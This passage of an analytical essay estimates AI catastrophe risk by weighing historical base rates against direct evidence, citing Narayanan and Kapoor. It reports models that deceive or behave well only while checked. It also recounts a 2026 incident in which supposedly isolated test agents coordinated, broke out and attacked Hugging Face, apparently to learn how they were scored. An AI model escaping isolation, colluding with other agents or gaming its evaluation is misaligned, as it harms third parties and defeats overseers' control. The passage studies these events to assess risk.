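An optimist who starts from a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and counts ten survivals in full arrives at 5%. Weighting each survival at 0.3, because AI may be different, raises this to 7.7%. Also treating one of the ten technologies as having carried a one-in-three chance of catastrophe raises it to 8.5%. Allowing a 10% chance that the anthropic shadow is real adds about 0.15 points. Together, these corrections should raise the optimist's estimate from 5% to about 8.6%, and most of the increase comes from doubt that AI is like the earlier technologies.

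### Evidence about AI itself

Humanity's record with earlier technologies is a poor substitute for studying AI itself. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions on a disastrous scale, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements showed which. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mostly from events that haven't happened yet.

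If AI's danger is partly of this kind, direct evidence can easily outweigh the historical record. Suppose a test gives a result that is ten times as likely if AI is a black ball as if it isn't. Someone who started at 5% should move to about 34%, and someone who started at 10% to about 53%. An equally strong result in the other direction should instead move them to about 0.5% and 1.1%. Either result would change their views far more than any choice about how much weight to give the past.

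Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary use to provide such evidence, because an organisation will give an AI system important decisions only after it has worked reliably on less important ones. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it.

This is a good reason to expect people to catch clumsy systems early. It is a weaker reason to expect them to catch a system that behaves well only while people are checking it. Researchers had already observed some deceptive behaviour in leading models by 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's insides and use other AI systems to help detect it. How much any clean test result shows depends on whether they are right. A good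 record under one set of conditions may be weak evidence of safety under another, as with *Challenger*'s earlier launches on warmer days.

### AI's own near misses

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions with little supervision.) Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

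In an independent investigation published in August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

These numbers describe the size of one incident, which counts in the near-miss formula as a single event that did not become a catastrophe. The 700 agents that joined were in contact with each other, so they are not 700 separate near misses, just as two generators that fail because of the same contaminated fuel are not two independent failures. As with the Norwegian rocket, we can learn almost nothing from one harmless ending about how likely the next such event is to lead to something much worse.

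The breach is more informative about particular safeguards. The isolation failed, and the victim disclosed the attack four days before the developer worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks come mainly from deploying systems rather than developing them, but these agents did real damage to another company during a test. The agents also resembled the robot that steals paperclips, since they broke into a company's systems in pursuit of a narrow task. As Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, the agents' owner stopped them, though a week after the attack ended.

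Other incidents took longer to become known. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby language, and a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. Both happened before the Hugging Face attack but became public after it, so a count made in mid-July would have missed them. Counts for recent months are probably still too low for the same reason. The institute warns about underreporting because the European Union's reporting requirement has important limits and American state laws may be poorly suited to such incidents.

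The public AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it reflects journalists' choices about what is newsworthy, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. A breach at a well-known company is more likely to appear in it than a similar one that a developer noticed and fixed quietly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can estimate how often accident precursors happen because it knows how many reactors are running and for how long. Estimating a comparable rate for AI would require knowing how many similar tests were run, including those in which nothing went wrong.

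These incidents could mean that the safeguards worked. The victim noticed the attack within days, the developer traced and contained its agents, and investigators published an account about six weeks later. People can use that account to improve the next test, just as regulators responded to the 2010 "flash crash" in the US stock market by introducing new limits, including circuit breakers that halt trading. Automated trading is thought to have played a part in that crash. The incidents could also mean that warnings are accumulating. Known incidents occurred in three consecutive months, and in at least one, a barrier people were relying on did not hold.

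Whether the Hugging Face breach is evidence of strong or weak controls depends on how likely a contained breach is under each. Suppose that with strong controls, a breach has a 5% chance of happening in a given year and people contain 99% of breaches, while with weak controls, the chance is 50% and people contain 90%. A contained breach is then about nine times as likely with weak controls. As with the spacecraft that survived by luck, the fact that the breach happened is much more informative than the fact that it ended harmlessly.

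But developers with strong controls might expect individual barriers to fail quite often and rely on others behind them. If such developers would have a breach in 40% of years, a contained breach favours the hypothesis of weak controls by only about 1.1 to 1. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents, so the breach is strong evidence against relying on isolation, but much weaker evidence against a system with other barriers in case isolation fails.

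The two readings can also both be right. Suppose developers ran 100 risky tests in one year and had one breach, then ran 1,000 the next year and had three. Each test would have become about a third as likely to cause a breach, which is evidence that people were learning. But with three times as many breaches, the annual risk of a catastrophe would have tripled unless each breach had become less likely to escalate. The chance of escalation could rise as systems become more capable or fall as containment improves.
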